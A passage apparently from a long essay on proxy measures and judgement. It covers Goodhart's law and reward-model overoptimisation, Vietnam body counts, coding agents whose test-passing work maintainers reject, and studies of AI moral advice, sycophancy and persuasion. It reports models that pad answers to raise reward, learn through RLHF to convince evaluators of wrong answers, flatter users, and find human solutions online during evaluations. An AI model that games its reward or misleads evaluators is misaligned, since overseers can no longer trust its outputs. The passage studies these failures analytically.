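|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
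| Normal | 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| Cauchy | 100 | 46 | 0.06 |
| Cauchy | 10,000 | 4,600 | less than 0.001 |

With normal errors, a longer search finds a better plan, although the gap between score and value grows. If the errors are Cauchy, a longer search finds a plan with a higher score that is no better than one picked at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove a general result of this kind in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They call Goodhart's law weak when increasing the measure further doesn't help the goal, and strong when it does harm. Which version applies depends on how common very large discrepancies between the measure and the goal are.

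In the table, the extra search neither helps nor harms, because the errors are unrelated to the plans' value. It would do harm if the plans whose scores most overstate their value were also worse than average, as the plan with 40 ambulances probably is.

### Learning a score from people's choices

No simulator can score advice, essays or most other things that language models write, so developers build a score from people's choices. They show raters two answers to the same question and record which one each rater prefers. They then train a network called a reward model to give every answer a number, r. The usual formula assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer a to answer b depends only on the difference between their numbers:

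P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

If the numbers are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. A lead of one point makes it 73 per cent, and two points 88 per cent. The training procedure adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model rates highly.

The reward model learns only from the raters' choices, so a fault affects the reward only if raters notice it. Suppose an answer contains a serious mistake that one rater in ten spots. If those raters choose a correct answer instead and the others split evenly, the correct answer wins 55 per cent of the time. The formula gives it a lead of ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.2 points. Suppose also that a warm opening sentence wins 65 per cent of comparisons between otherwise identical answers, which gives a lead of 0.62 points.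 Training then rewards a language model about three times as much for adding the warm opening as for correcting the mistake. If the two effects add up, a warm answer with the mistake beats a plain correct one about 60 per cent of the time.

Even careful raters can misjudge advice, since they may have only a minute to assess it and its faults could take a year to appear. Persuasive writing can also mislead them. The ratings for caring in the tutoring experiment may have had a similar problem.

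*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how a reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality, because informative answers tend to be both long and good. Training a language model on that reward then makes its answers longer but no better, because padding adds no information. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) lists this as a separate form of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy and the goal are correlated but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. According to the 2022 paper, its own models were unlikely to manipulate the reward deliberately because they were too weak, but later models might.

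Developers commonly add a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its original behaviour, which keeps its answers closer to the kinds it gave before. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that whether this works depends, as in the table, on how common very large errors in the reward are. If they are rare enough, developers can relax the penalty and the answers keep getting better. If they are common, a model can earn an enormous reward while being no more useful than before training. Reassuringly, the reward models they tested seemed to have few very large errors, but they warn that future rewards may be different, because many real-world quantities take extreme values fairly often. The test also concerned only the size of the errors, and even a reward model with small errors cannot learn to value something that never affected a rater's choice.

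### Counting in Vietnam

Armies had trouble with proxy measures long before anyone trained a reward model. In a conventional war, a commander can usually tell from a map who is advancing. In Vietnam, the United States and its ally, the Saigon government, were fighting insurgents for control of the population, and progress was much harder to see. American headquarters therefore relied heavily on numbers, most notoriously the body count, which was the number of enemy dead that units reported.

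The count did not show whether the enemy could replace their losses. If the enemy stopped fighting, the count could not show whether they were too weak to go on or were waiting for a better moment. A HistoryNet review of a book by the historian Gregory Daddis describes this problem and adds that the Army tended to measure whatever was easy to measure, such as shells fired, operations conducted and ambushes set, even where these were poor signs of progress.

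Units also changed what they reported. The Wikipedia article *Vietnam War body count controversy* cites the American officer David Hackworth as saying that units often invented figures because senior officers pressed them for results. Units could also raise the count by including dead civilians. In a poll of generals who had commanded in Vietnam, 61 per cent said that the body count was "often inflated". Some blamed the intense interest of Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, and General William Westmoreland, the commander in Vietnam. These generals had a motive to blame their superiors, but they were also admitting that their own army had filed false reports.

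The total body count for the whole war may have been more accurate than the separate reports. Many communist soldiers died where American and South Vietnamese troops could not count them, and these uncounted deaths may have offset the invented ones. But even if the errors cancel in the national total, a general still can't tell which of his battalions is fighting well. If he promotes the officer with the highest count, he is quite likely to promote one who exaggerates.

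The Hamlet Evaluation System, in use from 1967, was meant to measure something closer to the purpose of the war. Each month it rated how far the government had "pacified" each hamlet, or brought it under secure control. The ratings depended on the personal judgement of more than 250 American district advisers, who had a reason to report improvement because they were rating districts they were there to help. A quiet hamlet was also hard to interpret, because it might be safe or so firmly under the insurgents' control that they had no need to attack anyone.

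These ratings show less evidence of outright invention than the body counts, and they evidently contained some information. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, a later academic study, used the ratings to examine attacks on civilians and found that killings depended on how much control each side had over an area, as existing theories predicted.

According to War on the Rocks, the Hamlet Evaluation System was one of dozens of reporting systems at the headquarters, and mainframe computers in Saigon processed the figures day and night. Staff produced about 14,000 pounds of reports a day, but without a clearer strategy, nobody knew how to interpret them. A more accurate count would not have solved this problem, because the commanders first had to decide what winning would mean, which calls for what Aristotle meant by practical wisdom.

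Some critics of military statistics want better ones instead of fewer. In *The Haunting Rhymes of America's Wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan*, Bithorn (2014) argues that commanders in Afghanistan misjudged the war because their measures focused on enemy activity. He recommends a system like the one that rated hamlets in Vietnam.

### Code that passes its tests

Programming allows a direct comparison between an automatic score and expert judgement. Programmers write tests, small programs that check whether code gives the right results. In a shared project, they must also submit each change to maintainers, who decide whether to merge it into the main version. The maintainers consider both whether the change works and whether other people can understand it and build on it.

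METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet model (*Research Update*, 2025). The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed all of the original programmers' tests, which the agent could not see, in 38 per cent of attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's changes by hand and judged that none was ready to merge.

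Four of those 15 changes had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three broke the project's formatting rules. METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to repair such a change, or a third of the time a maintainer had taken to do the whole task. So the agent's work had some value, though less than passing every test would suggest. METR excluded several other attempts from the results because the agent had found the human solution online.

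This was a small study of one simple agent, and METR's staff, not the projects' maintainers, judged the changes. In a larger comparison from March 2026, four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. Nearly all of these changes had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real programming problems.

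The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had merged years earlier, and they accepted only 68 per cent of them. Even after an adjustment for this strictness, they would have rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below their test score. The maintainers rejected some changes for untidy style, and others because they broke something else in the project or did not solve the original problem.

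The models had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and try again. The newest model dates from September 2025, so the gap may be smaller now. OpenAI notes that programmers often write tests to check one particular solution, so the tests may also reject a different solution that works. Epoch AI now labels the whole benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* argues that benchmarks in general can overstate or understate what a system will do in use, because they tend to use tasks that are easy to specify and mark.

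One reason to expect measured scores to overstate models' abilities is that developers increasingly train models on tasks that a computer can mark. METR suggests that this would make models better at those tasks than at work that no automatic test covers, such as documentation.

### From lines of code to software that people use

A change that a maintainer merges is still a proxy for value, since people write software to be used. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. They compared developers who started using AI tools with similar developers from the same week one year earlier, and measured output at several stages between writing code and releasing a finished version.

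The table gives their estimates for developers who adopted automatic completion, then agents that work alongside a programmer, and finally agents that work alone. A commit is a set of changes that a programmer saves together, and a pull request is a request to merge such changes.

| What the researchers counted | Level after adoption, as a multiple of the level before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
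| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A company that paid its programmers by the line of code would conclude that AI had made them 17 times as productive. Part of this increase may be padding, since AI agents tend to write wordier code. The gain also shrinks between writing code and releasing it, and Demirer and colleagues attribute most of that decline to the people who still have to review the code and prepare it for release. If reviewers can handle only a limited number of changes each week, faster writing mostly makes their queue longer.

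They also looked at four large software marketplaces. The number of new apps per month on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 before early 2025 to about 100,000 by April 2026. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 per cent.

Many of the extra apps may not be very good, or people may have limited time to discover and try new ones. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell which. Their data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use and include no direct measure of quality. The developers chose when to adopt the tools, although the researchers found no such lasting jump when developers adopted a paid GitHub subscription without AI features.

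It is also hard to tell whether AI saves programmers time. In the first half of 2025, a METR experiment found that experienced developers took about 20 per cent longer with AI tools. When METR began a new experiment that August, many developers declined to join because they did not want to work without AI. The new experiment therefore probably missed the developers with the most to gain from AI. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) consider the new data unreliable.

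People's own estimates can be much larger than other measures. In METR's investigation of Anthropic, covered in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), staff who used the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Over the previous year, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Both figures can be right, because someone can do a task 12 times as fast without speeding up the whole company by that much. But outsiders cannot easily examine the reasons for the difference. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

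### Research that the experts rejected

Choosing what to measure is part of research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers for the questions they had studied. They gave each question to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of access to the model, and computers for experiments. The agent could not find the answers online because the papers were unpublished. The original researchers then graded the agent's paper as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

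The authors who reviewed the agents' two papers gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without help, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and abandoned them too soon. One agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and spent the remaining days defending the claim that no such method could work. The author who reviewed its paper called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

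The agents also asked other AI programs to review their drafts. These reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts would later find, but they listed the fatal ones alongside a lot of minor ones, and the agents gave them all about equal weight. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have started again, and their own review program never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. They had accurate criticism but lacked a sense of which criticisms mattered. This resembles the failure that Johnson and colleagues describe, in which a system has plenty of strategies but manages them badly.

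Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked results to get a better grade, so that does not explain the poor papers. The evidence is still limited, because there were only two research questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The paper also acknowledges that some members of the team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Repeating one task with an OpenAI model gave similar results.

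Newer agents do better on shorter research tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. These tasks are much shorter than the projects Kirgis and colleagues set, and leave less room for choosing the wrong question. A new trial on whole projects would show whether the agents' judgement has also improved.

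### Expert graders and unmeasured judgement

If automatic scores leave out too much, experts can grade the work instead. OpenAI did this with GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created the tasks from their own work, and experts compare a model's finished product with a professional's without knowing which is which. The experts can object to anything they notice, such as a report that is accurate but useless to the client, so nobody has to list every fault in advance. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) found that the best models were already approaching the professionals in quality, and developers have released much stronger models since. Expert comparisons like these are better evidence of useful work than a multiple-choice score, and the results count against the idea that models only do well where a computer does the marking.

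The experts' grades are still a proxy, because each grader sees a finished document, not what happens when somebody acts on it. The professional who set the task has also already decided what needs doing, which would be much of the manager's job in the care home. Because expert grading is slow, OpenAI offers an automatic grader for the 220 tasks it has published. A developer who trained a model against such a grader would again be rewarding whatever the grader detects. Measurement may also be falling behind the models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in their paper's title that AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

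Expert judgement also has errors, and they are easy to miss without measurement, so distrust of scores is not a good reason to rely on judgement alone. The maintainers turned down almost a third of the human changes that their projects had accepted. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, and Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. Without these experiments, each committee's decisions would have looked more reliable than they were. The comparisons of clinicians with formulas, and Kahneman's discovery about his own assessments of officer candidates, also depended on measurement.

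The body counts did so much damage partly because careers depended on them. A county could record what its emergency managers expected on each flood night, what they decided and what happened to the residents, without ranking anyone by the results. The managers would then have less reason to distort the figures, and they could still learn whether their hunches about icy roads were reliable.

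## When people accept advice from a machine as wise

A county would need years to build such a record of flood nights. Until then, the emergency manager and the residents' families have little to judge by except a program's advice and its stated reasons. They may accept the advice because it is good or because it sounds wise.

### What people look for in a wise person

Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents*, asked people to compare ten characters in pairs. The characters included a scientist, a teacher, a doctor, a 12-year-old, a 75-year-old and the participant. For each pair, participants said which character would be more likely to fit a description, such as "think logically" or "care for others' feelings", when facing a hard choice with no clear answer. There were 19 descriptions in all, and participants also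 rated how wise each character was.

The researchers had expected cultures to differ, but the answers followed the same two dimensions in all eight cultural regions. Reflective orientation covers thinking before acting, looking at a problem in several ways, controlling emotions and using past experience. Socio-emotional awareness covers caring about other people's feelings, considering their perspective and recognising that one might be wrong. Participants gave the highest ratings for wisdom only to characters they thought had both. But the two did not count equally. Leaving out a constant, the fitted model is

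wisdom rating = 0.51R − 0.15S + 0.09RS

where R is a character's reflective orientation and S is the character's socio-emotional awareness, as the participant sees them. One more unit of S changes the rating by −0.15 + 0.09R. Extra awareness therefore lowers the rating of an unreflective character and raises it only when R is high. Participants thought the scientist and the teacher were about equally reflective and the teacher was more aware, yet they rated the scientist as wiser. Rudnev and colleagues suggest that people may admire someone who gives indiscriminately without thinking him wise.

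The samples did not represent their countries. The 19 descriptions came from earlier research, so participants could not add their own. Participants also knew very little about each character. Characters with higher social status consistently scored higher on reflective orientation, so participants may have judged partly by occupation.

None of the characters was a machine. But a language model can easily write advice that covers several sides of a problem, acknowledges everyone's feelings and expresses some doubt. A reader who judges wisdom by these signs will find them even if the advice is bad.

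### A newspaper columnist and a language model

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' ethical questions in The Ethicist, a New York Times column. In a 2025 study, Danica Dillion and her colleagues compared his advice with GPT-4o's. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 American participants rated advice on 50 dilemmas. The participants judged GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. The researchers had not told them that some of the advice came from AI.

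As early as 2023, Howe, Fay and colleagues reported similar results in *ChatGPT’s advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*. They took 50 questions from ten advice columns, and their 404 participants thought ChatGPT's replies were more balanced, complete and empathetic than the columnists'.

Style may explain part of this, since GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than Appiah did. The same doubt applies to *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), in which 299 American adults preferred GPT-4's explanations of why an action was wrong or acceptable to explanations by undergraduates. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the difference to the model's writing style.

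The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a more basic objection in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*. A rater who reads quickly may struggle to accept an answer that Appiah reached after long thought. Marcus sees no reason to treat the average opinion of such raters as more reliable than Appiah's.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) dealt with some of these problems in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. They used GPT-4 and showed it one of Appiah's replies so that it would imitate his style. All 20 of their dilemmas appeared in the column after GPT-4's release, so the model could not have memorised Appiah's answers. They also recruited 17 ethics experts (mostly academics, with a few clergy), business students and people from an online platform.

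Participants who compared the two pieces of advice without knowing the source chose GPT-4's 57 per cent of the time. The figure was 60 per cent for the online participants, 56 per cent for the experts and 51 per cent for the business students. Only the online participants' preference was statistically significant. Just 11 of the experts made this comparison, too few to rule out a clear preference among experts in either direction. Still, the experts did not reject GPT-4's advice as shallow, though Marcus's objection might suggest they would.

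Terwiesch, one of the researchers, accepts that the quality of advice is hard to separate from its delivery, because a persuasive adviser can also persuade people that the advice is good. The participants judged advice given to strangers, and nobody followed up with the people who had written to the column.

### Harder cases and newer models

An adviser's job is also easier when the problem arrives as a letter to an advice column, because the letter's writer has already noticed that something is morally at stake and has left out most of what is irrelevant. The emergency manager has to notice for herself that the ice matters tonight.

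*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability by comparing six models from 2024 and early 2025 with people who had no training in philosophy. The first 12 cases came from earlier research, and their wording made the moral issue obvious. None of the models did significantly worse than the people on any measure in these cases, and each did better on at least one. The researchers then wrote 12 new cases that mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones and avoided morally loaded words. Raters thought three of the six models were worse than the people at identifying what mattered in the new cases.

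For the new cases, the team also collected answers from professional philosophers, and the raters rated these no better than the other people's answers. Philosophers may have no special skill with everyday dilemmas, or untrained raters may be unable to recognise that skill. In the second case, the raters' preference for a machine over Appiah would not mean much.

More recent models do well at a task that resembles the manager's idea of moving the residents upstairs. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave people and models dilemmas with two options and asked them to write two more. One had to be a compromise that kept something important from each side. The other had to reframe the conflict, for example by considering someone the original options ignored. The people were graduate students or had graduate degrees.

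GPT-5's compromises won 58 per cent of head-to-head comparisons and the human writers' won 29 per cent. For reframed options, the figures were 68 and 24 per cent. Specialists in philosophy also scored GPT-5's reframed options higher on checklists about duties, consequences and character. But GPT-5 and the human writers were nearly level on whether those options would work in practice, winning 44 and 43 per cent of comparisons. Nobody tried the options, and Choi and colleagues note that ideas in other fields often seem better before they are tried than after.

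Using a model to judge such advice would be risky. In Choi and colleagues' study, people offered all four options picked one of the two new ones about 60 per cent of the time, whether a person or GPT-5 had written them. Fifteen language models picked a new option 41 per cent of the time when a person had written the new ones, but 82 per cent of the time when GPT-5 had. The human-written and GPT-5-written options came from different dilemmas, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, a developer who uses one model to assess another's wisdom may largely be measuring a preference that the models share.

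### What the label does

In their main experiment, Meincke and colleagues randomly divided 642 people into three groups and gave each person five of the dilemmas.

| What the group knew | How often they chose the AI |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only, before seeing any advice | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, and who wrote each | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, but not who wrote them | 53.7% |

The rise from 27 to 47 per cent is hard to interpret, because the question changed too. The first group said whose advice they would prefer to receive, while the others said which piece of advice was more useful. The second and third groups answered the same question about the same texts, so the seven-point difference between them shows the effect of the label.

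Participants also rated each piece of advice for usefulness on a seven-point scale. Based on the published estimates, naming the sources raised Appiah's average from 4.94 to 5.18 and lowered GPT-4's from 5.05 to 4.90. The drop for GPT-4 was not statistically significant. People may have been favoring the human expert more than they were penalizing the machine.

Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion when people reject a machine's advice even though it is better than the alternative. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term in 2015, after finding that people wrongly avoided an algorithm once they had seen it make mistakes. Jennifer Logg and her colleagues later described the opposite, algorithm appreciation, in numerical tasks such as forecasting a song's place in the charts. People are more resistant to machines when the decision is a moral one. In 2018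 Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported that people are averse to machines making moral decisions. But Gray also worked with Dillion on the comparison with Appiah, in which people rated a machine's moral advice highly when they didn't know where it came from.

Dietvorst's participants became less willing to use the algorithm after watching it work, whereas Meincke's participants seemed to view the AI more favorably after reading what it wrote. The type of task may explain this. People can see when a forecast was wrong, but they can't see whether ethical advice in an experiment would turn out badly, because the experiment ends before anyone acts on it. People who use such advice for years might become more wary of it, as Dietvorst's participants did with forecasts.

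Seeing the AI's advice did not always make people more likely to choose it, even in the short run. In four of the 20 dilemmas, people who had seen both its advice and Appiah's chose the AI less often than people who had seen neither. These dilemmas, such as what to do about unattended beach gear, were less emotional than the rest. Appiah had told the reader plainly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract. Someone who has to decide tonight whether to call the ambulances may also find the advice too abstract.

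In Garcia, Qian and Palminteri's *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants read decisions and justifications by people and by two GPT-3.5 models, which are now very old, and guessed the source of each. They were right about two times in three. In dilemmas such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to save five others, they agreed more with the models' answers than with the human ones. But they agreed less with answers they believed came from AI, whatever the true source.

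This may not be pure prejudice. The participants formed their own beliefs about who wrote each answer, so some may have disliked an answer first and then concluded that a machine wrote it. They tended to disagree with answers that weighed costs and benefits, perhaps because they expected a machine to reason that way, but neither model was more willing than the human respondents to sacrifice one person for several. The manager's planning program does rank options by expected deaths, so people might resist it for the same reason even when its ranking is right.

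### Flattery, persuasion and convincing mistakes

Even if hiding the source removed every prejudice about machines, people might still accept bad advice because they liked it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) compared participants who got advice about personal conflicts from a model that flattered them with others who used a model that did not. Those who had used the flattering model were less willing to take steps to repair the conflict, yet they thought its answers were better, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

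The flattering model was also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Considering other perspectives is one of the signs of wisdom in the study by Rudnev and colleagues, but participants in that study were judging how characters would handle a choice. People may be much worse at noticing that this sign is missing when the advice takes their own side. Sometimes the other person is to blame, so making up is not always right. But the model flattered people whether or not they deserved it, so their approval of its advice could not show that they were in the right.

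Training a model on human ratings can unintentionally teach it to make convincing mistakes. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using models that answered questions and wrote programs. Under an imperfect reward, the models learned to persuade human evaluators even when the answer was wrong. When the team instead rewarded only correct answers and programs that passed every test, correctness improved, but the evaluators' approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, this training did not reward good explanations, and the models' explanations often left evaluators unsure.

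So people's approval did not reliably match correctness in either experiment. Wrong answers had become convincing in the first, while the second had failed to make right answers convincing. The models are from 2024, and developers can reduce the problem by rewarding correctness where a computer can check it. But no computer can check how much the residents' wishes should count, so a developer training a model on such questions might have little to use except people's approval.

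Models have since become very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI systems competed with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters who had competed at world championships. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own issues, did research in advance, practised for hours and could win bonuses of £1,000. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

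The systems' advantage seems to come mainly from producing more information faster. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and message length, coached experts did as well as it did. More information can help people decide, and a donation to a children's charity does not show that the donor was manipulated. But a system that can out-argue a champion debater by producing more relevant-sounding facts could probably do the same in support of a bad plan, and a manager with two hours to decide could not check them all.

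*ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (2023) reports that ChatGPT argued sometimes for and sometimes against sacrificing one life to save five, depending on how the question was worded. Each participant in the experiment then read one of these answers, and the advice influenced people's own judgements. At least some of them must have accepted bad advice, since the two answers could not both be right.

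### Four combinations

Suppose a language model advises the emergency manager on the night of the flood warning. Its judgement may be good or bad, and she may or may not follow it.

| | She follows the advice | She refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Good judgement** | The model points out that the risk estimate comes from daytime transfers and suggests moving people upstairs. She checks the road report and agrees. | The model makes the same suggestion, but she does not trust computers and calls the ambulances. |
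| **Bad judgement** | The model produces three pages of reasons for evacuating at once, all of them based on the daytime estimate. She finds them convincing. | The model recommends the same evacuation, but she remembers the ice and keeps everyone inside. |

A survey that asks only whether managers follow the model's advice cannot tell the top row from the bottom one. How much acceptance reveals depends on how much more readily people accept good advice than bad. By Bayes' rule,

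odds that accepted advice is good = odds that any advice is good × (share of good advice accepted ÷ share of bad advice accepted)

If half of all advice is good, and managers accept 80 per cent of the good advice and 60 per cent of the bad, then 57 per cent of the advice they accept is good. If the developer then makes the model more persuasive, and managers accept 95 per cent of the good advice and 90 per cent of the bad, overall acceptance rises from 70 to 92.5 per cent. That would look like success, but only 51 per cent of the accepted advice is now good, so acceptance is almost no evidence that the advice is good.

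Later outcomes are better evidence if researchers collect them over many cases. For personal advice, they could ask both people in a quarrel a year later how things had gone. That would at least include the person the flattering model left out.

Experts can also challenge the model's reasons. One expert might ask where the estimate for the road comes from, and another might ask what the model would recommend if the upper floor had no power. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) gives some reason to think that models would do well. Professional philosophers had written a checklist for each of a set of moral dilemmas, listing what a good answer should consider. When three leading models answered the dilemmas freely, they covered about 70 per cent of the material on the checklists. When asked to write checklists of their own, the models covered 84 to 89 per cent and added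 many points that the philosophers had left out.

This supports Zhu and Lazar's claim that earlier tests underestimated models' knowledge. But four small, much weaker models covered 81 to 86 per cent of the points, and two of these four beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the test may be too easy to reveal much about judgement. Another language model also decided which points matched. A checklist only lists the considerations, while the manager has to decide which should prevail.

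For the challenge, the experts might do better to work from a short written answer, with enough time to check its facts, and to report the errors they find instead of whether the answer convinced them. A live argument with the model would be a poor way to run the challenge because AI systems do so well against debaters.

The third kind of evidence is the adviser's record, which people can easily misread. An adviser that answers ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin has only about a 5 per cent chance of getting at least eight right. But if 20 companies sell such advisers, the chance that at least one of them can advertise a record this good is about 68 per cent. A buyer should therefore ask for all the recommendations, recorded before anyone knew the results, and check whether the cases resemble her own. The emergency manager could learn very little about an adviser's judgement on floods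 from hundreds of good answers about unattended beach gear.

### Refusing good advice

People may also have good reasons to refuse advice that is right. When a decision affects others, its legitimacy depends partly on who makes it and who answers for it. Tonight's decision may determine whether the residents of the care home live or die. Reasonable people disagree about how far the residents' wishes should count against the risk of death, and they can't settle the matter by consulting records of past floods. So whoever decides for the residents owes them an explanation and should have to answer for the result. The families can question the emergency manager at a public inquiry, and the county can dismiss her, but neither would hold a program accountable. A defendant may similarly insist on a trial before a proper court, even if a law professor would reach a more accurate verdict.

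*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* uses MedEthEx, an early program for advising doctors, to illustrate the problem of moral disagreement. A medical ethicist trained it on cases such as a patient who refuses treatment. For each possible response, she scored how strongly it involved four duties (respecting the patient's choice, avoiding harm, doing good and being fair) and said which response was right. The program found a rule that fitted all her verdicts. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so a hospital would have had to choose which ethicist's views to give its doctors. Language models learn from far more people, but their developers still choose which raters to hire and which answers to reward, and patients have no vote on either choice.

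The manager can take the program's advice and answer for it herself, as officials do with advice from engineers, if she understands the reasons well enough to defend them and could realistically have said no. If she gave in because she could not keep up with the program's arguments, the county would be holding her responsible for a decision she hardly made.

If the program is right and the manager ignores it on principle, people may die, and a resident willing to take that risk cannot accept it for other residents. The legitimacy argument is also weak on questions of fact, since nobody needs an accountable official to calculate how high the river will rise. It is strongest when the decision depends on values, the people affected can be asked, and there is time to ask them.

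This argument makes the research on algorithm aversion harder to interpret. In Meincke and colleagues' experiment, people who had not yet seen any advice chose a human adviser 73 per cent of the time. Some may have been prejudiced against machines, but others may have wanted an adviser who could be ashamed of giving bad advice, which is not clearly a mistake. Meincke and colleagues suggest that organisations could let people consider AI advice before revealing its source, but warn that this raises questions of manipulation. If it matters who decides, people need to know the source before they commit to following the advice.

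Some scholars want the machine to play a smaller part. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes proposals for advisers that ask questions and challenge assumptions to help people reflect, instead of issuing verdicts. Such a program might ask the manager whether anyone has spoken to the residents since the forecast changed. She would still make the decision, but the questions the program left out could influence her.

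## Matching a machine's triage decisions to a trusted expert's

The county might accept a program's advice more easily if the program decided as the county's retired flood chief would. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, is trying this idea in a programme called In the Moment, which began in 2022. The programme deals with battlefield triage, which means deciding whom to treat first when there are more casualties than the medics can handle at once.

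The programme deals with what its manager, Matt Turek, calls difficult decisions. These are decisions on which trusted people disagree and no correct answer exists, and which somebody has to make under uncertainty, time pressure and conflicting values (DARPA, 2023). In its founding announcement, DARPA (2022) therefore planned to give trusted people and an algorithm the same scenarios and see where the algorithm's responses fell among theirs. *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to the system. Delegating requires more of a medic than following advice does, because the machine would make the decision.

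### From a medic's answers to a machine's choice

The researchers first measure how a medic decides. The medic reads short scenarios, each with a hard choice meant to reveal one tendency, and the answers give a score for that tendency. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a set of slides by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports the most recent results, which use four such tendencies.

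| Attribute | What somebody with a high score tends to do |
|---|---|
| Merit focus | Put patients who are not to blame for the situation ahead of those who are |
| Affiliation focus | Put patients from his own military unit first |
| Personal safety | Protect himself first when the scene is dangerous |
| Search or stay | Look for more casualties instead of treating the ones he has found |

The software company Kitware built systems that can imitate a given set of scores. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, describe the method. A language model reads the scenario, the definition of one attribute and all the options side by side, along with five similar examples that already have ratings. It writes a short reason and then rates how strongly each option expresses the attribute, from 0 to 1. It does the same for every other attribute. A simple formula then measures how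 far each option's ratings, o, are from the person's scores, t:

d = √((t₁ − o₁)² + (t₂ − o₂)² + …)

The system chooses the option with the smallest distance.

Suppose a medic scores 0.2 for merit focus and 0.8 for affiliation focus, so he cares little about blame and a lot about his own unit. Two soldiers are hurt in a lorry crash. The driver, who caused the crash, belongs to the medic's unit, and the passenger does not. The language model rates "treat the driver first" at (0.1, 0.9) and "treat the passenger first" at (0.7, 0.3). The first option is √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.14 from the medic's scores and the second is √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71, so the system selects the first option because it is closer.

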